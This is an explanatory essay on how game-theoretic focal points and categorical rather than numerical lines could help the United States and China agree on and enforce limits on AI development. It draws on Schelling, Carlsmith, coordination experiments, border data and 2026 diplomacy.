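# Focal Points and Boundaries in International Agreements to Restrict AI

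## The problem of agreeing where to draw a line

In an international agreement to restrict artificial intelligence (AI), states accept limits on the AI systems that they, or companies on their territory, build and use. Every such agreement needs a boundary between permitted and forbidden activity. Researchers and officials have proposed many boundaries, including a complete halt to the development of more capable systems, a cap on the computing power used for any one system, and a rule that humans make the decisions in war. The United States and China, the two leading developers, have not yet put any of these into a treaty.

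In November 2026 President Trump returned from a meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and told reporters that the two of them would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not explain what the guardrails would look like or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If both presidents are serious, their negotiators could draw the line in many places. They could ban all further development of more capable general AI (a halt), or ban only superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. They could cap training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, at 10²⁵, 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP). They could forbid AI systems to do AI research without human supervision, forbid models that would help an amateur make a pathogen, or limit how many advanced chips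 one data centre may hold. Even if a dozen such lines would each leave both governments better off than no agreement, the negotiators would still have to settle on one, and a stronger desire for restraint would not help them choose.

States can agree on a line and still fail to enforce it. In his essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, gives the example of biological weapons. The Soviet Union ran a huge weapons programme for many years under a convention that lacked effective verification, a way for states to check that others are keeping an agreement. Nobody doubted where the convention drew the line. Conversely, even excellent inspectors are of little use to two governments until they agree on what the inspectors should look for.

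Some lines on the negotiators' list are categorical and others are numerical. A categorical line separates one kind of thing from another, as a ban on any use of poison gas does. A numerical limit sets a value on a continuous scale, such as missile range or training compute. Both can serve as boundaries, but a numerical limit also requires the parties to choose a value, and the neighbouring values usually look about as good.

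### Coordination and common knowledge

Game theorists study situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. They call a combination of choices an equilibrium when no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. In a coordination game, each party does best by matching what it expects the others to do, so the game has more than one equilibrium. In the standard example, two drivers meet on a narrow road and pass safely if both swerve to their own left or both swerve to their own right, so each needs only to guess what the other will do.

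Unlike drivers choosing a side of the road, governments usually care which line they agree on, because the same line may restrict one of them much more than the other. Suppose two governments are choosing between a cap on training compute and a ban on AI systems that do AI research. Agreeing on the cap is worth 7 to the first government and 5 to the second, agreeing on the ban is worth 5 and 7, and failing to match is worth 2 to each. Both agreements are equilibria. If the second government expects the first to insist on the cap, it does better to accept 5 than to hold out and get 2, and the first should give way for the same reason if it expects the second to insist on the ban. With twelve acceptable lines, there would be at least twelve equilibria. Each government's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the other is guessing too, so the payoffs alone do not determine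 which line they will choose.

Negotiators can talk, but each delegation has a reason to claim that it could never accept the other's preferred line, and each knows that the other has that reason. Both delegations might privately be willing to settle for the same cap and still fail to agree, because each believes that the other is holding out for something else. They need their willingness to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A focal point, or Schelling point (after the economist Thomas Schelling), is an option that people or states converge on because each expects the others to see it as the obvious one.

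### Whether rivals want restraint at all

The twelve-line example assumed that both governments prefer some agreement to none. Many people doubt that this is true for AI. They describe the competition between states as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Two states in that position race even though each would prefer that both slow down, and only an outside mechanism, such as a treaty with penalties, can change the outcome.

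Carlsmith thinks this picture may make the situation look harder than it is. In his simple model of two rival countries, one country believes that if it builds superintelligence and its rival does not, the risk of human extinction is 50%, and it will lead the world order if humanity survives. If its rival builds superintelligence first, the risk is 60%, and the rival will lead the world order if humanity survives. If neither country rushes, the eventual risk falls to 10%, and the resulting world order is between the other two in value.

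The probabilities are Carlsmith's. As an illustration, let extinction have a value of 0 and a world led by you a value of 1. Rushing alone then has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and joint restraint has an expected value of 0.9 times whatever you think the shared order is worth. If the rival holds back, you therefore do better by holding back too when you value the shared order above about 0.56. This result doesn't depend on a treaty or on goodwill toward the rival. Racing while the rival holds back adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, so it makes sense only if leading the world is worth that extra risk to you.

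The calculation changes if your rival is going to rush. Suppose a world you lead is worth 1, a world your rival leads is worth 0.5, and the shared order is worth 0.75, halfway between the two. Holding back while your rival rushes gives you 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If you rush too and have an even chance of finishing first, you get half of 0.5 plus half of 0.2, or 0.35. Rushing is better because you think extinction is less likely if you finish first, and you prefer the order that would result.

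| Your choice | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

If the rival reasons in the same way about its own position, the game has two equilibria in which neither party randomizes. In one, both hold back, and in the other, both rush. (At most one government can be right that its own AI is the safer one, but each acts on what it believes.) Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after an example of Jean-Jacques Rousseau's. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. The stag is better for both, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases hares gets nothing.

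A government's best choice now depends mostly on what it expects its rival to do. On the values in the table, a government gains 0.175 by holding back if its rival does too, and loses 0.15 by holding back if its rival rushes. Holding back is therefore worthwhile if the government thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above about 46%. If it values the shared order at only 0.6, that threshold rises to about 79%. This arithmetic underlies Carlsmith's warning about self-fulfilling prophecies. A government that assumes its rival will rush will do so itself, which gives the rival a reason to rush too.

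Small changes in the values produce different games. If a government considers a world led by its rival no better than extinction, that world has a value of 0 and the halfway order has a value of 0.5. Joint restraint then yields 0.45, less than the 0.5 from rushing alone, and rushing is also the better choice if the rival rushes. Since joint restraint still beats joint rushing, which yields 0.25, this is a true prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith also describes a more hopeful possibility, in which two rushed projects might fail in different ways, so that the second adds risk to the first. With the values in the table, an even race carries a 55% risk of extinction. If the extra danger raised that figure above about 74%, restraint would be the better choice even against a rival who rushes, and joint restraint would be the only equilibrium.

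Among other things, the model leaves out the benefits of safe AI that restraint would delay. A government that values those benefits highly will value joint restraint less. It also leaves out the possibility that players are irrational or wrong about the odds. Carlsmith's most damaging caveat is that a party may not believe in the risk. If every extinction probability in the example is set to zero, rushing alone yields 1 and joint restraint yields 0.75, so this party rushes whatever it expects the other to do. An even race also yields 0.75, so any loss from delay makes it prefer the race to joint restraint. Such a government is in neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma, because it has nothing to gain from an agreement. A party that does believe in the risk should expect it to rush and, on the values in the table, should rush too. A well-chosen line cannot resolve this disagreement,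 because it is about facts.

When both governments accept the danger, the choice of line affects whether they can cooperate in the stag hunt. In the table, "hold back" is a single action that both sides recognise. Suppose instead that one government gives up very large training runs while the other gives up AI systems that do AI research. Each sees the other doing what it has given up, and may conclude that the other is rushing. Its confidence that the other will hold back may then drop below the 46% that restraint requires, and both may start to race although both preferred mutual restraint. A shared line guards against this by fixing what counts as holding back.

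A poorly placed line can let states keep competing in areas the agreement does not cover. Carlsmith worries that if states limit computing power but cannot verify that others have stopped researching better algorithms, they will keep competing on algorithms, perhaps in secret. Each state would then have reason to distrust the others and to leave the agreement early, or not to sign it at all.

### Diplomacy up to November 2026

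Governments have so far been more willing to talk about AI than to agree on any limit. On September 24, 2026, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI, as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). During the same weeks, Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After Xi visited Washington that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

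The United States and China do not use the same name for AI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A few days later, a Chinese spokesperson referred to an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", as quoted in Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The difference could matter for a treaty, because researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than any human, while the Trump administration uses it to mean AI in general. A ban on superintelligence would be narrow under the researchers' definition but would abolish the whole AI industry under the administration's.

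Pressure for restraint also came from inside the industry. On September 12 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match it. Within two days, the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed the commitments. Evaluators can give outsiders a view of what a company is building, which any line would require, but they do not fix a point at which the company must stop. The accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed at the White House on September 29 does not fix such a point either. The Associated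 Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and places no obligation on any other state.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American aims for the dialogue on November 10. He expected the two governments to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and confirmed a direct channel for them to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These steps are modest, but the channel could help create common knowledge of a danger, since each government would know what the other had been told.

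Nine days later, in Shenzhen, Xi urged Trump to work with China to keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a breakthrough. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Bessent afterwards described an understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions, but that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

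A Chinese official trying to work out which game Washington is playing would find mixed evidence. Trump promised joint guardrails, but he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and called the technology "almost completely good", as VOA reported. In the week of the summit, his Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres. Others in the United States want much more restraint. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in late November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, after Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that humanity could lose control of such systems.

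Other states are joining separate groups. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 members, and it soon had 37. The American-led Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on securing AI supply chains, has 26 signatories. *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, likens the two groups to Cold War blocs but notes that Kazakhstan belongs to both and that Australia and Singapore kept their AI channels with Beijing open. By its account, the Chinese group aims to widen access to AI and its governance and the American one aims to reduce dependence on China, so neither group's purpose is to limit AI development. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

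## How a focal point selects one agreement among many

Two governments that would each accept any of a dozen different lines need a reason to expect the same one. Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980), looked for such reasons by giving people puzzles whose payoffs didn't favor any one solution. In the best known, you have to meet someone in New York City. You have never discussed a place or time with them, you cannot contact each other, and you know only that the other person has the same instructions. More than half of the people he asked chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

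Two people trying to meet each go where they expect the other to go, which depends on where they think the other expects them to go, and so on without end. Schelling concluded that people escape this regress by looking for an option so obvious that each is sure the other is sure of it. Any option will work if enough people see it as the obvious one. He called his sample unscientific, and suspected that so many people chose Grand Central partly because he had asked people in New Haven, Connecticut. But people also did well on puzzles that didn't depend on local knowledge. Asked to name the same side of a coin as a partner, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. Asked to divide $100 into two piles in the same way as a partner, 36 out of 41 split it equally.

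### What makes an option stand out

An option usually needs to be unique as well as noticeable to become a focal point. Schelling gave people maps and asked them to choose a place on them to meet a partner. On a map with one house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house. The four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one. If a map had three equally striking houses, two people who each chose a house would have only a one-in-three chance of meeting.

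Simplicity helps for a similar reason. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to pay a total of $25 in tax, and each had to propose a split without consulting the other. Most respondents (five of the six given the higher income and seven of the ten given the lower) split the tax in proportion to income, with $15 for the higher earner and $10 for the lower. A graduated tax might have been fairer, but nobody could guess which graduated rates the other person would choose. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people chose an equal split. Negotiators who bring more considerations into a discussion of where to draw a line may therefore find it harder to agree on one, even if every consideration is relevant.

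Precedent and the status quo can also single out an option. Schelling noted that several oil-royalty agreements in the Middle East had converged on a 50-50 division within a few years of the Second World War. In one of his puzzles, one player had a sheet marked with an X and the other had a blank one. They won money only if exactly one sheet had an X at the end, in which case the player with the X got $3 and the other got $2. Most people in both roles left the sheets as they were, although this gave the player with the blank sheet less. An opening proposal can have the same effect. When one player had proposed a letter just before the organiser cut off communication, eight of the nine people who received the proposal chose that letter.

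Prominence depends on what people know and on what they know about each other. Schelling observed that ordinary people lost on a circular plain might go to its centre, but only a mathematician would expect to meet someone at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. Nationality can also matter. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) describes an experiment in which Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing offered American and Indian participants three options, two that favoured one player and one that paid both equally. When the experimenters made an unequal option prominent, Indians were more likely than Americans to follow the prompt. Americans responded more strongly when the equal option was prominent. American and Chinese officials may likewise differ over which line is the obvious one, and they may not realise that they differ.

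Some kinds of prominence narrow the choice without settling it. When Schelling asked 41 people to name the same amount of money, 38 chose a power of ten, but only 12 chose the most popular answer, $1,000,000. Negotiators who want to cap training compute may face a similar problem, because the natural candidates are powers of ten and there are several to choose from.

### Bargaining between rivals

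Rivals care where they end up, unlike two people trying to find each other in New York, so Schelling changed the coin puzzle to give the players conflicting interests. If both chose heads, player A got $3 and player B got $2. If both chose tails, the amounts were reversed, and if they failed to match, neither got anything. Sixteen of 22 people in A's position and 15 of 22 in B's still chose heads. Most of the B players accepted the smaller prize because they expected A to choose heads, so choosing tails would probably have left them with nothing.

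He called this tacit bargaining, in which the parties communicate incompletely or not at all. In one of his puzzles, two commanders each want as much territory as possible but also want to avoid a battle. Each must order troops to a line on a map, which shows a river and several roads, without consulting the other. If the lines overlap, the troops fight, and if the lines leave a gap, the position is unstable and a clash follows. In each role, 14 people drew their line exactly along the river. The other 15 produced 14 different lines. A road might have served as well, but the map had only one river and more than one road.

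Prominence also matters when the parties can talk, though the reason is less obvious. Schelling argued that negotiators usually have a range of possible agreements that both would accept if they had to. Anywhere in that range, each side knows that the other would rather concede a little more than go home with nothing. A negotiator therefore needs a stopping point that the other side will believe. Someone who has demanded 60% and comes down to 50% can plausibly stay there by asking "If not here, where?" That question has no force at 49%, so the other side will expect further concessions. Isoni and colleagues draw attention to a second argument of Schelling's, about deadlines. If talks must end at a known moment, the last offers are in effect silent and simultaneous, so the option that would be obvious without talking also influences earlier offers.

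The chapter containing these arguments first appeared as an article, *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (1957), and many of its examples come from Asia. In Korea, the thirty-eighth parallel was a strong candidate for a stopping line. The main alternative was the narrow waist of the peninsula, where an army could halt without suggesting that it meant to go further. The water's edge was the line between the Chinese Communists and the Nationalists on Taiwan. If either side had held part of the other's shore, the boundary would have been unstable, because any line inland would have differed from nearby lines only by degree. Schelling gave a similar explanation for the armies' restraint over poison gas in the Second World War.

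These are interpretations of history, and Schelling did not claim that they showed how often rivals succeed in limiting a conflict. He thought people could use his analysis to work out where to look for terms, including terms that treat one side unfairly. He also thought that much of the skill in bargaining lies in preparation, because the way people formulate a problem affects which answer looks obvious. A committee dividing "dues" may reach a different result from one dividing "taxes". Similarly, negotiators who frame AI as a question of hardware will notice different possible boundaries from those who frame it as a question of what models can do.

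### Why it is rational to choose the prominent option

Game theorists have had trouble explaining why choosing the obvious option is rational. Suppose you and a partner win if you both say heads or both say tails. If you are certain what your partner will say, you should say the same. But your partner can reason the same way, so this doesn't tell either of you what the other will say. Heads is more familiar, but that doesn't change anyone's payoff.

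One group of explanations starts from a player who does not think about others. In a level-*k* model, a level-0 player picks an option by instinct, perhaps favouring the one that catches the eye. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player the best response to a level-1 player, and so on. If matching on heads pays the same as matching on tails, and instinct favours heads even slightly, players at level 1 and above always choose heads. They can therefore coordinate without reasoning endlessly about what each expects the other to expect.

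In team reasoning, which Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed, each player asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do?" and then does their part. Suppose two players must pick the same square from three blue ones and a red one. They always succeed if both follow the rule "pick the red square", but only one time in three if both follow the rule "pick a blue square". A player who reasons as a member of the pair therefore picks red. Such a player needs to believe that the other sees the situation as a joint problem, but doesn't need to predict anyone's instincts.

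Team reasoning and level-*k* accounts give similar answers when both players want only to match, but they can diverge when the prominent option pays one player more. A team reasoner can still use prominence to choose between two outcomes whose payoffs differ only in which player gets more. A level-*k* player has to predict whether a naive partner would respond to the prominent label or to the money. If the partner would respond to the money, the label may have no effect.

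### Experiments with equal and unequal payoffs

In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) ran a controlled test of the idea by comparing people who answered open questions as they liked with people who earned money for matching a partner's answer. The comparison matters because two people with the same tastes may give the same answer without trying to match. According to Isoni and colleagues' review, this and many later experiments have established that people find focal points easily when everyone's payoffs are equal.

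People coordinated much less well when their payoffs were unequal. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked people to choose between two Chicago skyscrapers, one of them the famous Sears Tower, and to imagine a University of Chicago student as their partner. With equal payoffs, 90% of 60 people chose the Sears Tower, so two people drawn at random would match 82% of the time. With very slightly unequal payoffs, only 60% of 99 people chose it, which lowers the match rate to about 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

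The same researchers ran a simpler game in which players chose between options called X and Y. When a match paid each player $5, 76% chose X, so the expected matching rate was 64%. They then changed the payments so that a match on one option paid the first player more and a match on the other paid the second player more. The less favoured player always got $5. When the favoured player got $5.10, the expected matching rate fell to 38%, below the 50% expected from choosing at random. It was 46% when the larger payment was $6 and 47% when it was $10.

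Crawford and colleagues suggested that level-*k* reasoning could explain the pattern, and a simplified calculation shows how. Suppose that naive players ignore the labels and, 52% of the time, choose the option that pays them more. You expect to face such a player. If your better option pays $5.10 and the other pays $5, insisting on your better option is worth 0.48 × $5.10, or about $2.45, and giving way by choosing the other is worth 0.52 × $5, or $2.60. You therefore give way, but your real partner makes the same calculation and also gives way, so you fail to coordinate. If your better option pays $10 instead, insisting is worth $4.80, so you both insist and again fail to coordinate. The choices in the experiment differed in the directions this reasoning predicts. With the ten-cent difference, players who would earn more from X chose it less often than the others did, and with the larger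 differences most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more.

*Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* (Parravano and Poulsen, 2015) found that larger sums made people more likely to choose the prominent label when payoffs were equal, but had no effect on matching rates when payoffs were unequal. This gives governments little reason to expect that the seriousness of AI will help them coordinate when their interests differ.

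Prominence regained some of its effect when researchers made the task look more like bargaining. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, showed two players a grid with a base for each and some discs worth money. Each player claimed discs without seeing the other's claims. If their claims didn't overlap, both kept what they had claimed. Otherwise, both got nothing. In some games one disc lay near each base, which made "take the one nearer to you" an obvious rule. In others the positions gave no such hint. The researchers measured efficiency, the share of the available money that players could expect to collect.

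| Value of the two discs | Efficiency with one disc near each base | Efficiency without that cue |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

The improvement was statistically significant for values of 6 and 5 and of 8 and 3, though much smaller than with equal discs. With values of 10 and 1, the cue made almost no difference. The rule of taking what is nearer may have worked better than the letter X because people already use it to divide things in ordinary life.

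In the unequal games, one player always ended up with less money, and the players also disagreed about which outcome was better. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng later separated these two effects with a "pizza night" game, in which the same player gets more wherever the two meet, so they have no reason to disagree about the place. Their review reports that players agreed more often in this game than when their interests conflicted, even when one got 17 and the other 4. Inequality made agreement somewhat less likely, but conflict over the choice had a larger effect. People seem fairly willing to coordinate on an arrangement that favours someone else when no alternative would favour them.

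Hiding the payoffs may not get around the conflict, even though players who do not know which option is better for whom seem to have less to fight about. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) told some players only the values of their own discs. These players claimed the near disc less often than players who knew for certain that their interests conflicted. Uncertainty about who will gain from a line on AI may therefore not make it easier to agree on one.

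Neither theory fits all of these results. Wolff (2017) cites work by Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden, who gave players the same set of options in three kinds of game: coordination games, games in which both players try to choose differently, and hide-and-seek, in which one player tries to match the other, who tries to avoid a match. A level-*k* model could not account for the choices in all three together. In *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, Isoni and Sugden (2025) found that players mostly made the kind of claims team reasoning predicts, although some players whom the layout favoured did not accept the advantage. People may well use different kinds of reasoning in different games, so a negotiator cannot assume that the other side will treat the choice of a line as a joint problem, even if both sides would benefit from doing so.

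### Lines that favour one government

Almost any line on AI will favour someone. A cap on training compute burdens a country with plenty of chips more, and a ban on AI systems that do AI research places a greater burden on the country whose laboratories rely on them most. In the earlier example of two governments choosing between these lines, agreeing on the cap gave them gains of 5 and 3 compared with failing to match. This split is more lopsided than the 6-and-5 game on the bargaining table and less lopsided than the 8-and-3 game, so, based on the laboratory results, a prominent line would probably help somewhat but not guarantee agreement.

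Students playing a game once for small sums are a poor model of two governments that have been negotiating for months, because governments talk, act through teams, and can return to a question. The evidence on teams is mildly encouraging. In an experiment by Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng, described by Isoni and colleagues, two-person teams chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when payoff differences were small.

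Communication changes more, partly contrary to Schelling's expectations. In a 2014 version of the disc game, players had 90 seconds to make and revise their claims while watching each other's. They usually collected all the money available and, once sure of that, tried to divide it as equally as possible. The position of the discs affected the outcome mainly when several divisions were equally good on both counts. Isoni and colleagues infer that prominent labels may have only secondary effects once people can bargain openly. For a treaty on AI, this would mean that a line's prominence matters most among lines that both governments already regard as about equally fair, and that a very prominent line could still fail if it burdened one side much more than the other.

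But governments have a harder time judging equality than the players who bargained over money for 90 seconds, who could read the values off the screen. Nobody can say with confidence how much the United States or China would lose from a cap on compute over ten years, because that depends on how the technology develops. Negotiators may fall back on a form of equality that anyone can see, such as the same numerical limit for both countries. Both may think this unfair, the leading country because it gives up more and the other because it never catches up.

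Letting one side speak first can break a deadlock of this kind. Russell Cooper and colleagues studied a game in which each player preferred a different outcome. Without any help, the pair reached the first player's preferred outcome only 19% of the time. When the first player could send a nonbinding message about their intended choice, and the other player couldn't reply, the figure rose to 96%. According to the review, just moving first raised it to 62%, even though the second player didn't see the move. Washington and Beijing can both send messages, so neither will keep this advantage for long, but other governments will notice if only one has proposed a definite line.

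### Evidence from borders

Territorial borders give some idea of how states themselves behave, since every possible border favours one side somewhere along its length. In *The Making of the Territorial Order*, Carter and Goemans (2011) collected data on new international borders created by secession, partition and force in the twentieth century. They found that states mostly reused earlier administrative frontiers, such as provincial boundaries, and did not generally follow the distribution of nationalities or seek easily defended terrain.

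Carter and Goemans argue that an old frontier helps with two problems. In the short term, two governments have to choose one line among many, and the old one is already on everybody's maps. In the long term, officials and residents on both sides have to keep treating the same line as the border, which is easier if they did so before. Carter and Goemans also found that borders along earlier frontiers had fewer territorial disputes, and that those disputes were much less likely to lead to armed confrontation.

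These results fit Schelling's theory, but they do not show that the choice of line caused the peace. States on good terms may be more likely to accept an old frontier and less likely to quarrel later, whatever line they choose. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 new borders arise between friendly states and 100 between hostile ones. Friendly states use the old frontier 80% of the time and hostile states 40% of the time. Disputes occur on 10% of friendly borders and 50% of hostile ones, regardless of where the line runs. Disputes would then occur on 28 of the 120 borders that follow old frontiers (23%) and on 32 of the 80 that do not (40%). A researcher who did not know which states were friendly would see a large benefit from old frontiers, although there was none.

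Comparing secessions only with secessions, and conquests only with conquests, would remove part of this bias, because borders that an army imposes probably differ in both respects from those that two governments negotiate. Some bias would remain, since some secessions are much more bitter than others. In a later article, *The temporal dynamics of new international borders* (2014), Carter and Goemans wrote that researchers had barely begun to identify the mechanisms that produce border disputes and make them escalate.

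Old frontiers also have practical advantages that have little to do with expectations. The courts, land records and roads on each side are already in place, so fewer people need to change what they do. A line on AI that national regulators already apply would have a similar advantage, because companies would already have procedures for measuring and reporting what it covers. If such a line lasted, its prominence would be only one possible reason.

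## Why yes-or-no lines are easier to enforce than points on a scale

Governments that agree on a line also have to respond when somebody crosses it, and some kinds of line make this easier than others. Schelling studied the question in wars, where enemies often kept to limits that no court could enforce. His *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted at length in the Isegoria blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), asks why the great powers used no poison gas against each other in the Second World War, when they could have settled on a rule that allowed some, such as gas only against soldiers, only for the defending side, or only after a warning. Some of these rules might have been fairer to both sides, but each raises questions about how much gas is allowed, where and when, which a rule of "no gas" avoids. Enemies bargaining tacitly therefore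 had few other rules to converge on.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of gas in war, but Schelling did not think the ban alone explained this restraint. The Protocol gave the parties a rule they could keep if they chose to, and the main penalty for breaking it was that the other side would use gas too. Japan used gas in China, whose army could not use gas in return. This fits the view that restraint depended on reciprocity.

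Schelling made the same argument about nuclear weapons. It is hard to say why an army may use ten of them but not eleven, or destroy an airfield but not a bridge. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (Schelling, 2005), he pointed out that by about 1960 engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Some military planners thought these small weapons should be exempt from the taboo on nuclear use, but governments treated them like any other nuclear weapon.

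People on both sides of the argument understood that small exceptions mattered. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, told the National Security Council in 1953 that the United States should break down the "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons. A year later he considered using atomic bombs to relieve a besieged French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Indochina, apparently in part to make such bombs acceptable elsewhere. Opponents of the neutron bomb, a small weapon designed to kill people with little damage to buildings, feared that because it seemed milder, commanders would be tempted to use it where they would not use other nuclear weapons, and that larger ones might follow. In the 1970s American arms controllers even rejected a plan to generate electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs underground. As far as Schelling could tell, they wanted all nuclear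 explosions to keep seeming bad.

Fear of retaliation partly explains why no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. It explains less about why the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan, or Britain in the Falklands, since the opponents there had no nuclear weapons. Still, nobody can test what would have happened without the taboo. Schelling said he did not know whether the tradition of non-use would have recovered if President Truman had used nuclear weapons in Korea.

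His argument explains why governments have trouble agreeing on where "some" should stop, but not why a numerical limit would be harder to enforce once they had agreed on it in writing. Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues offer an explanation from game theory in their 2018 draft paper, *Why norms are categorical*.

### Two states deciding whether to punish

Suppose that two states suspect a third government of breaking a rule, and each must decide separately whether to impose sanctions. Each wants to punish only if the other does, because a state that acts alone bears the cost and achieves little. A state gets *a* if both punish, *b* if it punishes alone, *c* if it abstains while the other punishes, and *d* if neither punishes. This is a coordination game, so *a* is greater than *c* and *d* is greater than *b*. Hoffman and colleagues use these values:

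| Your choice | Other state punishes | Other state abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Punish | *a* = 4 | *b* = 0 |
| Abstain | *c* = 2 | *d* = 4 |

If you think the other state will punish with probability *x*, punishing is worth *xa* + (1 − *x*)*b* to you and abstaining is worth *xc* + (1 − *x*)*d*. Punishing is better when *x* is greater than

*p* = (*d* − *b*) / (*a* − *c* + *d* − *b*).

With the values in the table, *p* is 4/6, so a state should punish only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other state will too.

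Now suppose the rule is to punish any government that kills more than 1% of its civilians. Each state estimates the deaths separately, and each estimate may be a little too high or too low. If your estimate is exactly 1%, the other state's is as likely to be above 1% as below it, so you think there is a 50% chance that it will punish. Punishing is then worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, and abstaining is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. Abstaining is therefore better, even if your estimate is slightly above 1%.

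At first this affects only a narrow band of cases. *The Emergence of Categorical Norms*, a later version of the work by Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues, gives a formula for how likely the other state's estimate is to fall on each side of the line. With the payoffs above, a state would abstain unless its estimate exceeded the line by more than about 37% of the largest possible error. But each state can work out that the other will abstain in this band, so the line has in effect moved up, and the same reasoning applies just above the new line.

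MIT OpenCourseWare's *Common Knowledge AND Global Games*, a 2013 set of lecture slides, works through this process for a line at 100,000 civilian deaths. Each state's estimate is accurate to within ten deaths, and a state acts only if it is at least 60% sure that the other will too. A state whose estimate is 100,001 thinks there is a 45% chance that the other's estimate is below 100,000. That leaves it less than 60% sure that the other will act, so it does not act either. Two fully rational states, each certain that the other is rational, would follow this reasoning to its end and never punish, however many deaths there were.

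States that learn from experience would take longer. By Yoeli and colleagues' formula, each round of adjustment in the MIT example raises the line by about two deaths, so the line would take around 47,000 rounds to rise from 100,000 to 200,000. If the estimates could be wrong by 10,000 deaths, it would take about 47 rounds. Better measurement could therefore keep the limit working for a long time in practice, even though the limit would still fail in theory.

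If states need less than 50% confidence in each other to prefer punishing, the line moves the other way. A state whose estimate is just below the line then prefers to punish, and the line falls until states punish on any suspicion. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread and a few players tried other strategies at random. Under the basic assumptions, numerical rules drifted until everybody always punished or nobody ever did.

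### Why a category can hold

Under a rule against any use of chemical weapons, each state asks only whether somebody used them. In Hoffman and colleagues' example, violations occur on 20% of occasions, and each state independently gets the answer wrong 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 occasions, 200 involve a violation. A state detects 190 of these and raises 40 false alarms, so it believes it has seen a violation 230 times. On about 183 of those occasions, the other state believes so too. A state that believes it has seen a violation can therefore be 79% sure that the other state believes the same.

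This is more than the 67% it needs, so it punishes, which is worth about 3.2 compared with about 2.4 for abstaining. A state that sees no violation thinks there is only a 6% chance that the other has seen one, so it abstains. The rule of punishing only after seeing a violation holds for any *p* between about 0.06 and 0.79. Neither answer to a yes-or-no question leaves a state only about 50% sure of what the other will do, as an estimate close to a numerical line does.

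Governments cannot get this advantage by agreeing to ask only whether their estimates are above 1%. A government that estimates 1.001% still knows that number, and knows that the other government may have estimated 0.999%.

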